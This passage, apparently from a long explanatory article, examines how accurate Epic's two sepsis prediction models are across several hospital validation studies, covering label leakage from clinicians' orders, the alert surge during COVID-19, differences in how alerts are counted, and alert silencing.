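Finding a patient whom doctors are already treating achieves little, so the researchers also looked at when each patient received antibiotics. They counted treatment as timely if it began before sepsis or within three hours of its onset. Of the 843 patients the model caught, 183 had not received timely antibiotics. Of the 1,709 it missed, 60% had received them anyway. The remaining figures follow by subtraction:

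| Patients with sepsis | Timely antibiotics | No timely antibiotics |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 660 | 183 |
| No alert | about 1,025 | about 685 |

An alert had the best chance of helping these 183 patients, who made up 7% of all patients with sepsis. The researchers cited this as evidence of the model's low value, saying, in a line quoted by Fierce Healthcare, that it identified only 7% of septic patients "who were missed by a clinician". That wording makes the result sound worse than it was, because it can be read as 7% of the patients clinicians missed. The model flagged 183 of the roughly 870 patients whom clinicians treated late, or 21%.

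Even so, 21% is low, and lower than the model's 39% among patients whom clinicians treated promptly, so the model was better at finding patients who needed its help less. This may be partly because obvious cases are easier for both doctors and software to recognize. It may also be because the model drew on what the doctors had done.

In a statement that Jercich quotes, Epic said the model would probably have identified 183 patients "who otherwise might have been missed". But staff would have had to answer 6,971 alerts to reach them, or 38 for each patient. This is worthwhile only if the benefit of reaching one such patient outweighs the burden of 37 other checks. A hospital might accept that for an illness as deadly as sepsis if each check took a minute. It would also need to know how many of the 183 an alert would have helped, which the study could not measure because no alerts went out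 during the stays it used.

### Learning sepsis from bills

Developers train a model like this on data from past patients labelled as having had sepsis or not. Epic took its labels from billing codes, the diagnoses hospitals record when they charge for care. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh objects that hospitals and departments bill differently, so codes alone don't reliably show who had sepsis. Payment rules can also change the codes. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) mentions that US hospitals documented measurably more sepsis when they were paid differently for it than for other causes of death.

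A bill also doesn't record when sepsis began. According to Singh, Epic set the onset at the time the clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. If a doctor recognised sepsis six hours late, the training data placed its onset six hours late. If nobody recognised it, the patient might have no sepsis code and would then count as an example of a patient without sepsis. The model learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis rather than when patients would develop it, and the difference matters most for the patients whom doctors overlook.

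An earlier test shows that the model could look better when sepsis was defined by the diagnosis codes used for billing. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) tested the model on 8,206 stays at five Colorado hospitals. One author worked for Epic. The model had an AUROC of 0.73 and, at a threshold of 5, a sensitivity of 66% and a PPV of 44%. The hospitals' existing early warning score had a lower AUROC of 0.62.

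Much of the difference between a PPV of 44% in Colorado and 12% in Michigan comes from the base rate. By the codes, 18% of the Colorado stays involved sepsis. An alert there multiplied the odds of sepsis by about 3.5. Multiplying the odds by the same amount at Michigan's base rate of 7% gives a PPV of about 20%. The remaining gap, from 20% to 12%, reflects some mixture of differences in the label, the timing of the scores, the threshold and the patients, which the two studies can't separate.

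Epic has a reasonable defence of its choice. A company spokesperson, in a report in the AI Incident Database, pointed out that Sepsis-3, the current international definition, did not exist when Epic developed the model. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently. Part of the fall in AUROC from Epic's range to 0.63 therefore comes from a change in the outcome the researchers tested the model against.

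Sepsis-3 doesn't settle when an alert should sound, either. For *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. An alert five hours before that definition was met would look early in a validation study but come two hours after the average time these clinicians chose. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* tested a locally trained model and found that its accuracy and lead time varied substantially with the definition.

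### Orders that reveal the doctor's suspicion

The model's inputs created another problem. Doctors order antibiotics for a patient because they suspect an infection, and the Epic model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Suppose a patient has a 3% risk of sepsis, which is odds of 3 to 97, and that an antibiotic order triples the odds in the model. The new odds are 9 to 97, a risk of about 8%. The score jumps from 3 to 8, passes the threshold of 6 and sets off an alert to the staff who have just decided to treat the patient. (Epic's actual weight for antibiotics may be larger or smaller.)

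If the patient meets the criteria for sepsis an hour later, a validation study counts the alert as a correct early warning, although the staff learned nothing from it. Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the answer has leaked into the inputs. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), Jenna Wiens, who led the later Michigan study with Kamran, says she suspects that the model's data encode "clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis".

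Such inputs also make the score depend on local habits. Finlayson and colleagues warn that a model's output can change greatly when a hospital introduces a new order set, a standard bundle of tests and treatments that staff can order together. If a hospital asked nurses to order sepsis tests sooner, its scores could change even if its patients stayed the same.

Doctors' orders reflect what doctors suspect, which would be valuable for forecasting how many intensive care beds a hospital will need tomorrow. But they are a poor basis for an alert meant to make a doctor suspicious.

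The Colorado data already contained a sign of the problem. The model reached its threshold a median of seven hours after staff first drew blood to test for lactate, which often rises in severe sepsis. Bennett and colleagues acknowledged that the hospitals' existing sepsis programme may already have noticed some of these patients. They added that the model did not run in emergency departments or on every ward, which may explain part of the delay.

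### Accuracy before treatment begins

Kamran and colleagues measured how much of the model's accuracy came from scores produced after clinicians had acted. They used 77,582 Michigan stays from October 2018 to December 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. For each stay they took the highest score up to a cut-off time, and they did this for three cut-offs. The strictest was the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture (a test for bacteria in the blood), any of which might mean that staff were treating sepsis.

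| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity at 6 | PPV at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

For the same patients, the model looks strong in the top row and useless in the bottom one. A PPV of 5% is about what a hospital would get by choosing patients at random when 4.9% of them develop sepsis. The top row includes scores from after sepsis had set in, so it can't measure prediction. Yet Kamran and colleagues point out that other institutions had reported strong results for the model by counting every score in a stay.

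The figure in the middle row is close to the 0.63 from the 2021 validation, which also stopped counting scores at the onset of sepsis. That cut-off still includes many scores that follow a doctor's decision, because staff usually act before a patient meets the formal criteria. Kamran and colleagues found at least one sign of treatment before that point in 85% of the stays with sepsis. The first sign was most often a lactate test.

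Leaked suspicion does not explain the whole fall from 0.62 to 0.47, because an earlier cut-off also gives the model less data. The median patient with sepsis had 22 laboratory and medication orders at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 on meeting the criteria. To separate the two effects, the researchers built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51.

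The comparison model lost 0.09 and Epic's lost 0.15, so more than half of Epic's drop probably comes from predicting earlier. The remaining 0.06 is a rough estimate of what Epic's model gained from using clinicians' orders. The comparison model's score of 0.51 also suggests that the task is very hard. Once doctors have picked out the patients they recognise as septic, routine measurements taken before that point may contain little to distinguish the rest.

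The cut-off may also have been too strict, because a lactate test doesn't prove that a doctor has recognised sepsis. More than a third of the lactate orders came from order sets, so some may have been routine. Even a doctor who suspected sepsis and ordered the test could still benefit from a warning while waiting for the result. Kamran and colleagues also tried a more generous cut-off, the first order for antibiotics or fluids, regardless of any earlier tests. The AUROC was 0.55, still close to guessing.

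### Epic's reply

Epic objected mainly that the 2021 study used a hypothetical set-up without the tuning that should come before real use. It called the threshold of 6 low, suitable for a rapid response team that "wants to cast a wide net". It said a higher threshold would produce fewer false positives and suit ward doctors and nurses better.

Michigan Medicine used this threshold, which was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended. Changing it couldn't have altered the AUROC, which covers all thresholds at once. The more serious failing was that the model missed 1,709 cases, two thirds of the total, even though it flagged many patients. A higher threshold could only have added to the missed cases.

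*Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA* (Schertz, Lenoir and colleagues, 2023), a larger study, tested a threshold of 8, the top of Epic's range. It compared Epic's model with three simple scoring rules in 60,507 admissions. At 8 or above, the model had better balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, than any of the three. Epic was therefore right that a higher setting can give useful results by some measures. But the model took longer to reach its threshold than two of the rules did, including SIRS, a checklist that uses signs such as temperature and pulse. According to EHRIntelligence, higher thresholds reduced false positives but led to more missed cases and longer delays.

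This conflicts with Epic's initial analysis, in which the model identified about 10% more septic patients than SIRS within the time window Epic studied. The two analyses defined sepsis and its onset differently, which could explain the conflict.

Epic also denied keeping the model secret. It said administrators at customer hospitals could see the full formula and its inputs, and that customers could read accuracy figures on a company website. If so, a hospital could have discovered that antibiotic orders raised the score, but outside researchers without a customer's access could not. The Michigan team complained that hospitals had to take "confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents" on trust.

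Finally, Epic pointed to hospitals where patients had done better. In 2021 it cited Prisma Health in South Carolina, where a study of 11,500 patients linked the system to a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths. Three years later, a spokesperson responded to Kamran and colleagues in Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*). The spokesperson said published work had found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis, and that patients received antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner without an increase in antibiotic use.

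Such results don't contradict the Michigan findings, because they reflect the combined effect of the score and the staff training, assigned responders and closer monitoring that usually come with it. The results also vary, and Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and others that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics with the Epic model. A hospital deciding whether to buy the model therefore can't assume that the software alone will produce the outcomes another hospital saw.

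### Why the results differed between hospitals

The first model's AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across outside tests, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Some of that variation comes from the testing method rather than from differences between hospitals. Kamran and colleagues got results from 0.47 to 0.87 at a single hospital by changing only which scores they counted. A fair comparison between hospitals requires the same definition of sepsis and the same cut-off at each one.

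In a 2023 study, Patrick Lyons and colleagues examined more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals in one network from January 2020 to June 2022. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several health conditions and more patients with cancer. The researchers suggest that sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other illness in people who are already very sick. A cancer patient, for example, may have a fever and abnormal blood results for reasons unrelated to sepsis.

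This finding complicates the earlier worked example, in which only the base rate changed. In real hospitals, sepsis is more common where patients are sicker, and the model has more trouble ranking sicker patients. Lyons and colleagues concluded that sepsis models may be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients. Those hospitals also tend to have less sepsis, which lowers the PPV, so better ranking there wouldn't guarantee less work per case found.

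Emergency departments pose a different difficulty because most people arrive with no diagnosis and little recent data. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, tested the model on 145,885 visits in 2023 to two public hospitals in Houston, Texas. They used the Sepsis-3 definition and a threshold of 6. The model alerted on 7,183 visits, just under 5%, compared with 18% of stays at Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 5,433 visits, and 2,253 of those had an alert.

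By that count, the sensitivity was 41% and the PPV 31%, both better than at Michigan. But the count included alerts at any time during the visit or subsequent hospital stay, and half of the 2,253 came after sepsis had begun. When Ostermayer and colleagues counted only sepsis within six hours after an alert, they found 550 true alerts and a PPV of 7.6%. The same alerts therefore had an NNE of about 3 by the first method and 13 by the second.

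The six-hour sensitivity of 14.7% excludes 1,703 patients with sepsis whose alerts fell outside the window, but includes all 3,180 who had no alert. Dividing the 550 patients with alerts inside the window by all 5,433 cases gives 10%. Elsewhere the paper reports 1,126 alerts in the six hours before sepsis, about twice as many, and does not reconcile the two figures. The median lead time was zero, and even by the higher count, only about one in five patients with sepsis had an alert in those six hours.

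The Houston hospitals showed the alert only when someone opened the chart of a patient whose score had reached 6, which may have delayed it further. If a patient was getting worse in a busy department and nobody opened the chart, the score could pass the threshold without anyone seeing an alert. This is a serious weakness for triage, because the system alerted staff only to patients who already had some of their attention.

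The alerts were also live during the study. They could have prompted doctors to order blood cultures and antibiotics, both of which the study's definition of sepsis required, so the model may look better than it was.

### The alert surge of April 2020

In April 2020, three to four weeks after Michigan's hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient, nurses reported that the number of sepsis alerts had risen to a level that, in Singh's words, "felt untenable". The hospital paused the alerts more than a year before its researchers published their validation of the model.

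*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) used scores from four health systems, including Michigan's, to check whether the same thing had happened elsewhere. The study aligned the hospitals' data by the date of the first COVID-19 case and counted at most one alert per patient per day, at a threshold of 6. The figures below are daily totals for all 24 hospitals.

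| Week beginning | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

From the first row to the fifth, the number of patients fell by 35% while the number of alerts rose by 43%. The share of patients with an alert more than doubled. Larger hospitals generally had an increase, while smaller ones varied more.

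Cancelled operations explain part of the rise in the share of patients with alerts. Hospitals had sent home or turned away people awaiting planned surgery, who tend to be healthier than other patients. If none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would give a share of 14%, but the actual share was 21%. Cancellations can't explain why the total grew by 410 alerts a day, or about 17 per hospital. Those alerts must have come from patients who were sicker than before, or who had a new illness that raised their scores.

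In July 2021, Finlayson and colleagues called the alerts spurious and blamed dataset shift, a change in cases or setting that makes a model behave differently than it did in testing. They said the pandemic had altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Before 2020, a feverish patient with rapid breathing had a fair chance of having a bacterial infection. During the first wave, many such patients had COVID-19 instead, and the model's weights dated from years before the virus existed.

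The other explanation is that the patients really were in greater danger. More than a quarter of people hospitalized with COVID-19 in the first wave needed intensive care or died, according to research that Wong, Cao and colleagues cite. An alert for such a patient might be wrong about bacterial sepsis but right that the patient needed urgent attention.

Alert counts can't show which explanation is right. The model's formula stayed the same, so alerts could increase only because patients' data changed, and both explanations involve such a change. They differ over how many alerts were correct. Suppose a hospital had 100 alerts a day before the pandemic, 12 of them true, and 143 a day after it began. If the extra patients had sepsis as often as the earlier ones with alerts, about 17 of the 143 would be true and the PPV would still be 12%. If all the extra alerts came from COVID-19 patients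 without sepsis, 12 would be true and the PPV would fall to 8%. Nurses would have 143 alerts to answer in either case.

Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so their study supports the claim that workload rose but not the claim that the alerts were spurious. Singh was an author of both papers, and the later one is more cautious. There is also some evidence that the model's ranking ability did not collapse. Kamran and colleagues report that the study of nine hospitals found the model separated patients with and without sepsis about as well whether or not they had COVID-19, despite a large difference in alerts. That doesn't rule out dataset shift, since a model can rank patients as well as before while its scores run too high for a new disease. It would then produce too many alerts at a fixed threshold, and a higher threshold might have corrected the problem.

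Michigan had good reason to pause the alerts whichever explanation was right. Staff had less time for each alert, so interrupting them was worthwhile only at a higher level of risk. Wong, Cao and colleagues add that hospitals had designed their responses to sepsis alerts around bacterial infection, so even a correct alert might have led staff to the wrong treatment for a patient with COVID-19.

Nurses noticed the problem before any published analysis did, but a hospital could also have detected it in its own figures. In the second week after the first case, the daily number of alerts across the 24 hospitals was slightly lower than before the pandemic, while the share of patients with an alert had begun to rise. A week later, the number of alerts was up by only 9%, which could pass for ordinary variation, but the share of patients with an alert had risen by more than half.

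## The second Epic model and how alerts are counted

Epic began work on a replacement for its sepsis model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan validation came out, and released it to customers in August 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). The new model is much better than the first at separating patients who will develop sepsis from those who won't. Hospitals still can't easily tell from published figures how many false alerts to expect, because the number varies several-fold depending on how alerts are counted.

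### What Epic changed

The second model uses gradient-boosted trees instead of the first model's fixed weights. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions about the patient, and each path through it ends in a number that raises or lowers the score. The training software builds the trees one after another, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. A tree might test whether the pulse is above 110 and, only if it is, whether the patient is over 65. The model can therefore score a fast pulse differently in old and young patients, which fixed weights can't do unless the developer adds that combination by hand.

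Epic also stopped using billing data to define sepsis and trained the new model on the Sepsis-3 definition. Wong and colleagues write that the revision addressed earlier concerns about the method, including the use of antibiotics as predictors. But *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026), a test of the model at nine Mass General Brigham hospitals, still lists medication records among the inputs. The list of inputs therefore can't show whether doctors' suspicions still influence the score. Tests that use only scores from before doctors act are better evidence.

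The third change lets each health system fit the model to its own past patients. At Mass General Brigham, Epic set the model's structure and inputs. The hospitals matched those inputs to their own records and trained the model on about 250,000 patient encounters from early 2023.

By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second model, by Epic's count, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. Researchers at Northwell Health later pooled 22 outside studies of Epic's prediction tools and found an average AUROC of 0.65 for its sepsis model. An Epic spokesperson replied in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that most of those studies had tested first-generation models. That is a fair defence of the new model, but the findings still matter for organisations using the old one.

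### Tests at four health systems

Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh, who had worked on the 2021 Michigan validation, were among the researchers who tested the second model at four health systems. The study covered 227,091 hospital and emergency department encounters, 7,401 of which involved sepsis. Each site had tuned the model to its own patients. To compare sites, the researchers found the score cutoff at each one that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

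| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Share with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinicians acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

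Epic told the researchers in a Microsoft Teams meeting that its own tests had given AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86. Only Michigan's AUROC fell below that range.

The first model ran in the background on the same patients. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the sites, and its PPV ranged from 7% to 14% when set to catch 60% of cases. The second model did better at every site and every threshold. It had some advantages, since Epic had trained it on the definition of sepsis used in the test and each site had tuned it. Its alerts were also live, which could have inflated its results as in Houston. But sepsis rates didn't change after the switch, so the live alerts probably can't explain much of the gap.

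Most encouragingly, the second model's AUROC fell by no more than 0.03 at any site when Wong and colleagues counted only scores produced before clinicians acted, meaning before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. The first model's AUROC at Michigan had fallen to 0.47 on a similar test. In the cases it caught, the second model typically gave 1.4 to 7.1 hours' warning before the first such order, depending on the site.

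The evidence from Mass General Brigham is less clear. Ending the evaluation at the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic order left the model's AUROC unchanged at 0.89 under Sepsis-3, but ending it at the first lactate test reduced the AUROC to 0.75. Dutta and colleagues conclude that the model did not do significantly worse before clinicians recognised sepsis, but that holds only if a lactate order doesn't count as recognition.

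### Why one threshold does not fit every hospital

The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases was well below 20 at Michigan and well above 20 at the other three sites. Epic recommends a threshold of 25 for a hospital's first evaluation. That threshold would have caught fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan. At the other sites it would have caught more than 60%, but with extra alerts.

Local tuning is probably part of the reason. Each of the four sites fitted the model to its own records, so they run slightly different models, and a score of 20 may not mean the same thing at each. The scores also aren't probabilities. As Dutta and colleagues point out, a score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% risk of sepsis. In their data, the PPV never rose above 50%, even at scores that few patients reached. As with NEWS totals, a hospital must use its own records to convert the scores into risks before it can weigh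 drawbacks against benefits.

The best threshold also varies within a health system. At Mass General Brigham, a threshold of 9 best balanced sensitivity and specificity across all patients. It identified 82% of sepsis cases with a PPV of 11% and flagged about one encounter in five. For patients admitted through the emergency department, the best-balanced threshold was 18, which would still have flagged 36% of them.

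Age also makes a large difference to the model's results. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested an untuned version at three Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston. At a threshold of 25, it caught 67% of sepsis cases among patients over 69 and wrongly flagged about a third of those without it. Among patients under 34, it wrongly flagged fewer than 1% but caught only 35% of cases (19 of 54). The PPV was 23% in the younger group and 14% in the older one. A hospital could probably lower the threshold for younger patients and still check fewer patients per case found than in the older group, but 54 cases are too few to set that threshold with confidence.

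### Patients whom the model could not score in time

Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour of a visit until the result of a complete blood count, a routine laboratory test, is available. Scores without that result varied too much in the company's own tests. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within the first hour and had no blood count yet.

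The exclusion removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, 20% at MetroHealth, 15% in Oregon and 10% at Emory. None of these cases counts as a miss in the published sensitivity of 60%. At Michigan, catching 60% of the remaining 70% means catching about 42% of all cases. Across the four systems, the published percentages imply about 1,670 excluded cases in addition to the 7,401 analyzed. Including them, the model caught about 49% of all cases.

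The lower figure may overstate the harm. The definition of sepsis requires a culture and antibiotics, so staff had probably recognised many of these infections soon after the patient arrived, and an alert would have told them little. But the 60% figure is also misleading, because a reader could think the model gives some protection to every patient who arrives. It may give none for up to an hour, and a missing score doesn't mean that the patient is at low risk. If a worklist sorts patients by score and treats a blank as zero, the newest arrivals go to the bottom.

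Hospitals can shrink this gap by drawing and processing blood sooner, without changing the model. Wong and colleagues note that hospitals differ in how quickly they can do this, so the same software covers more patients at some hospitals than at others.

Other tests leave out similar cases. Tuttle and colleagues excluded 119 hospitalizations in which the first score arrived only as sepsis began, roughly one for every nine sepsis cases they kept. *P-WIN deployment*, a test of a model for children in intensive care, excluded deteriorations in the first hour after admission because no alert could have come early enough. These exclusions are reasonable for judging a formula, but a hospital judging its whole warning system needs to count the excluded patients.

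### Counting stays and counting scores

Encounter-level analysis counts one result per hospital stay, while prediction-level analysis counts one for every score the software produces. In an invented example, two patients arrive at 8:00, the software scores them every two hours, and the threshold is 25. Patient A develops sepsis at 19:00. Patient B never does and goes home that evening.

| Time | Patient A | Patient B |
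|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | 31 | 29 |
| 10:00 | 18 | 26 |
| 12:00 | 12 | 15 |
| 14:00 | 27 | 11 |
| 16:00 | 22 | 9 |
| 18:00 | 38 | 8 |

An encounter-level analysis uses each patient's highest score, excluding any recorded after sepsis begins. Patient A's highest score is 38 and Patient B's is 29. Both pass the threshold, so the analysis counts a true alert for Patient A and a false alert for Patient B. The model detected the only case of sepsis and ranked the two patients correctly.

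A prediction-level analysis needs a time horizon, which is how soon sepsis must begin for an alert to count as correct. With a 4-hour horizon, only Patient A's scores at 16:00 and 18:00 came close enough to the onset of sepsis. The 18:00 score is a true alert and the 16:00 score is a miss. Patient A's alerts at 8:00 and 14:00 came too early and count as false, as do both of Patient B's. By this count, the model produced four false alerts and one true alert.

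The AUROC is calculated by comparing each of the two scores that preceded sepsis with each of the ten that did not. The score of 38 is higher than all ten and the score of 22 is higher than six, so the score that preceded sepsis is higher in 16 of the 20 comparisons, which gives an AUROC of 0.80.

If the horizon is 12 hours, all six of Patient A's scores fall inside it, so her three alerts become true and only Patient B's two are false.

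| | Per stay | Per score, 4-hour horizon | Per score, 12-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| False alerts | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| PPV | 50% | 20% | 60% |
| Sensitivity | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| AUROC | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The scores are the same in every column. A longer horizon raises the PPV because more of the scores count as coming before sepsis. It can lower the AUROC, because a patient's readings many hours before sepsis may look like those of patients who don't develop it.

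The four health systems show the same pattern on a large scale. With the same thresholds as before, the NNE was:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per stay | about 8 | about 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Per score, 12-hour horizon | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Per score, 4-hour horizon | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |

The 12-hour figures give the number of high scores for each high score that sepsis followed. Wong and colleagues explain them as the number of alerts a hospital would have to manage or silence to catch one case, which isn't quite the same, because one patient can have many high scores before sepsis. In the invented example, the 12-hour NNE is only 1.7, yet staff would receive five alerts about one case of sepsis. The software also recalculates its score every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays above the threshold for two hours produces eight high scores, and few hospitals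 would page a nurse for every one.

The per-stay figures have a different weakness because they ignore when the alert came. In Oregon, a quarter of the cases the model caught had their first alert more than 81 hours before sepsis. Each of these cases counts as a success, although such early alerts are as hard to interpret as eCART's were at Yale.

Per-stay analysis also gives the model many easy comparisons. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of encounters were emergency department visits that ended without admission to that hospital, and very few of those patients had sepsis. The AUROC was 0.89 for all patients but 0.75 for those admitted from the emergency department. Emory and MetroHealth, the sites with the best AUROCs in the four-system study, also had the shortest visits, with a median of about five hours. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting infections that patients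 arrive with than those that begin in hospital. The many short visits may also have raised the AUROCs.

Counting every score can mislead too. Handler, Feied and Gillam (2021), in *Novel Techniques to Assess Predictive Systems and Reduce Their Alarm Burden*, imagine two models that each make ten predictions before every emergency. One model gets five of the ten right each time. The other gets all ten right for half of the emergencies and none right for the rest. Counting each prediction separately gives both models a sensitivity of 50%, although the first warns of every emergency and the second misses half of them.

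They would instead score each alert by its value to staff. In one of their examples, the first true alert for an event has a benefit of 1, a false alert has a harm of 1, and a repeated true alert has a harm of 0.2 because it interrupts people who already know. With one alert of each kind, the ordinary PPV is 2 ÷ 3, or 67%, but the benefit is 1 ÷ 2.2, or 45%, of the combined benefit and harm. The weights are a matter of judgement, so two hospitals could get different results from the same data.

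A simpler compromise is to count events for sensitivity and alerts for PPV. *Dynamic Survival Analysis for Early Event Prediction* (2024) calls these event recall and alarm precision. In the invented example with a 4-hour horizon, the model caught one event out of one, and one alert in five was correct. A ward manager wants to know whether the system warned of the patient's sepsis in time and how often it interrupted someone for nothing, and these two figures come close to measuring that.

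### The same patients counted both ways at Tufts

Tuttle and colleagues applied both methods to 31,951 hospitalizations between August and October 2024, of which 1,049 involved sepsis. The model ran in silent mode, which means that the software recorded its scores without showing them to staff. At a threshold of 25, the results were:

| | Per stay | Per score, 8-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
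| PPV | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts for each true one | about 6 | about 24 |

A hospital would conclude from the first column that the model is good and its workload tolerable, but from the second that the model is poor and that staff might soon learn to ignore it.

The researchers argue that per-stay analysis is biased in the model's favour. For patients with sepsis, they took the highest score in the eight hours before it began, a period nobody could identify in advance, and left out any earlier false alerts. Patients without sepsis also went home much sooner, after a median of 4.7 hours compared with 6.8 days, so the model had less time to give a false alert. The method works against the model when a patient without sepsis stays for a week, because that patient has far more than eight hours in which to reach a high score, but few such patients stayed that long.

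The AUROC of 0.62 at Tufts is much lower than the prediction-level results from other hospitals. Wong and colleagues found 0.75 to 0.86 with a 4-hour horizon and 0.75 to 0.85 with a 12-hour one. Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 with the same 8-hour horizon as Tufts, so horizon length can't explain much of the gap.

A difference in local tuning is one likely cause, because Tufts used Epic's general version while the other hospitals had fitted the model to their own patients. Tuttle and colleagues expect tuning would have improved their results. But the untuned model's per-stay AUROC of 0.86 was well within the range of the tuned versions at other hospitals, which suggests something else lowered the per-score figure.

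The way they calculated the AUROC is a likely explanation. For each hour of the stay, starting two hours after admission, they took each patient's highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. They calculated an AUROC for each hour and averaged the results, giving more weight to hours with more patients. Each patient was therefore compared only with others who had been in hospital equally long.

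Pooling all the scores makes the task easier. At Tufts, 72% of sepsis cases began within 12 hours of arrival, and scores were highest in the first two hours. In a pooled analysis, giving high scores early and low scores later improves a model's result. Even a score that depended only on time since arrival, and fell identically for every patient, would probably beat guessing. In the hour-by-hour analysis, it would get exactly 0.50, because all patients at the same hour would have the same score.

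Both comparisons matter when a nurse decides which patients to see first tonight. She has to choose between new arrivals and people who have been on the ward for days, which the pooled analysis reflects. She also has to choose among the new arrivals, and the hour-by-hour figure suggests that the untuned model would help her less with that.

### Alert silencing

Hospitals rarely let software repeat an alert every 15 minutes. Alert silencing suppresses repeat alerts about the same patient for a set time after the first. Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence and found that it substantially reduced the number of alerts at all four systems, although most of the remaining alerts were false. They conclude that silencing can reduce the workload but can't make alerts more accurate.

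Handler and colleagues are more optimistic about silencing, which they call snoozing. They argue that it can often raise the PPV without missing any more events. It can do this if it removes more false repeats than true alerts, as an 8-hour silence does in the invented example. Patient A's alert at 8:00 suppresses the one at 14:00, and Patient B's alert at 8:00 suppresses the one at 10:00. The alert at 18:00 still sounds. With a 4-hour horizon, one alert in three is now correct instead of one in five, and the model still catches the case.

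With a 12-hour silence after each alert, Patient A's alert at 8:00 would block further alerts until 20:00, an hour after her sepsis began, so staff would never receive the one alert that came at the right time.

The danger depends on how long the silence is compared with the horizon. Suppose a false alert sounds x hours before sepsis, the silence lasts s hours, and an alert is useful only in the last h hours. The silence ends x − s hours before sepsis, so the number of useful hours it blocks is:

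h − (x − s)

The useful time blocked can't be less than zero or more than the horizon, h. If each alert silences later ones for eight hours and the horizon is also eight hours, a false alert nine hours before sepsis blocks seven of the eight useful hours. A 30-minute silence could block at most half an hour of them.

When Tuttle and colleagues simulated silencing alerts for eight hours after each one, with an eight-hour horizon, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than guessing. They think early false alerts, which are common in patients who later develop sepsis, suppressed later alerts closer to the event. This is plausible given the timing at Tufts, where 13.6% of scores in the first two hours of a stay reached the threshold, compared with less than 3% of later scores. An alert in the first hour would block further alerts until about the ninth, and most sepsis began before the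 twelfth.

But the fall to 0.53 may exaggerate the damage. A correct alert might sound at hour two for a patient whose sepsis begins at hour nine. If the analysis treats a silenced patient as unflagged, it counts one success followed by several hours of failure, even if a nurse answered the alert and has been watching the patient ever since. Handler and colleagues argue that this is why ordinary measures can't assess silencing properly. The Tufts result is good evidence that silencing can hide useful alerts, but it doesn't show how many patients would lose their only timely alert. Before choosing how long to silence alerts, a hospital could use its own silent-mode records to count those patients for several lengths of silence.

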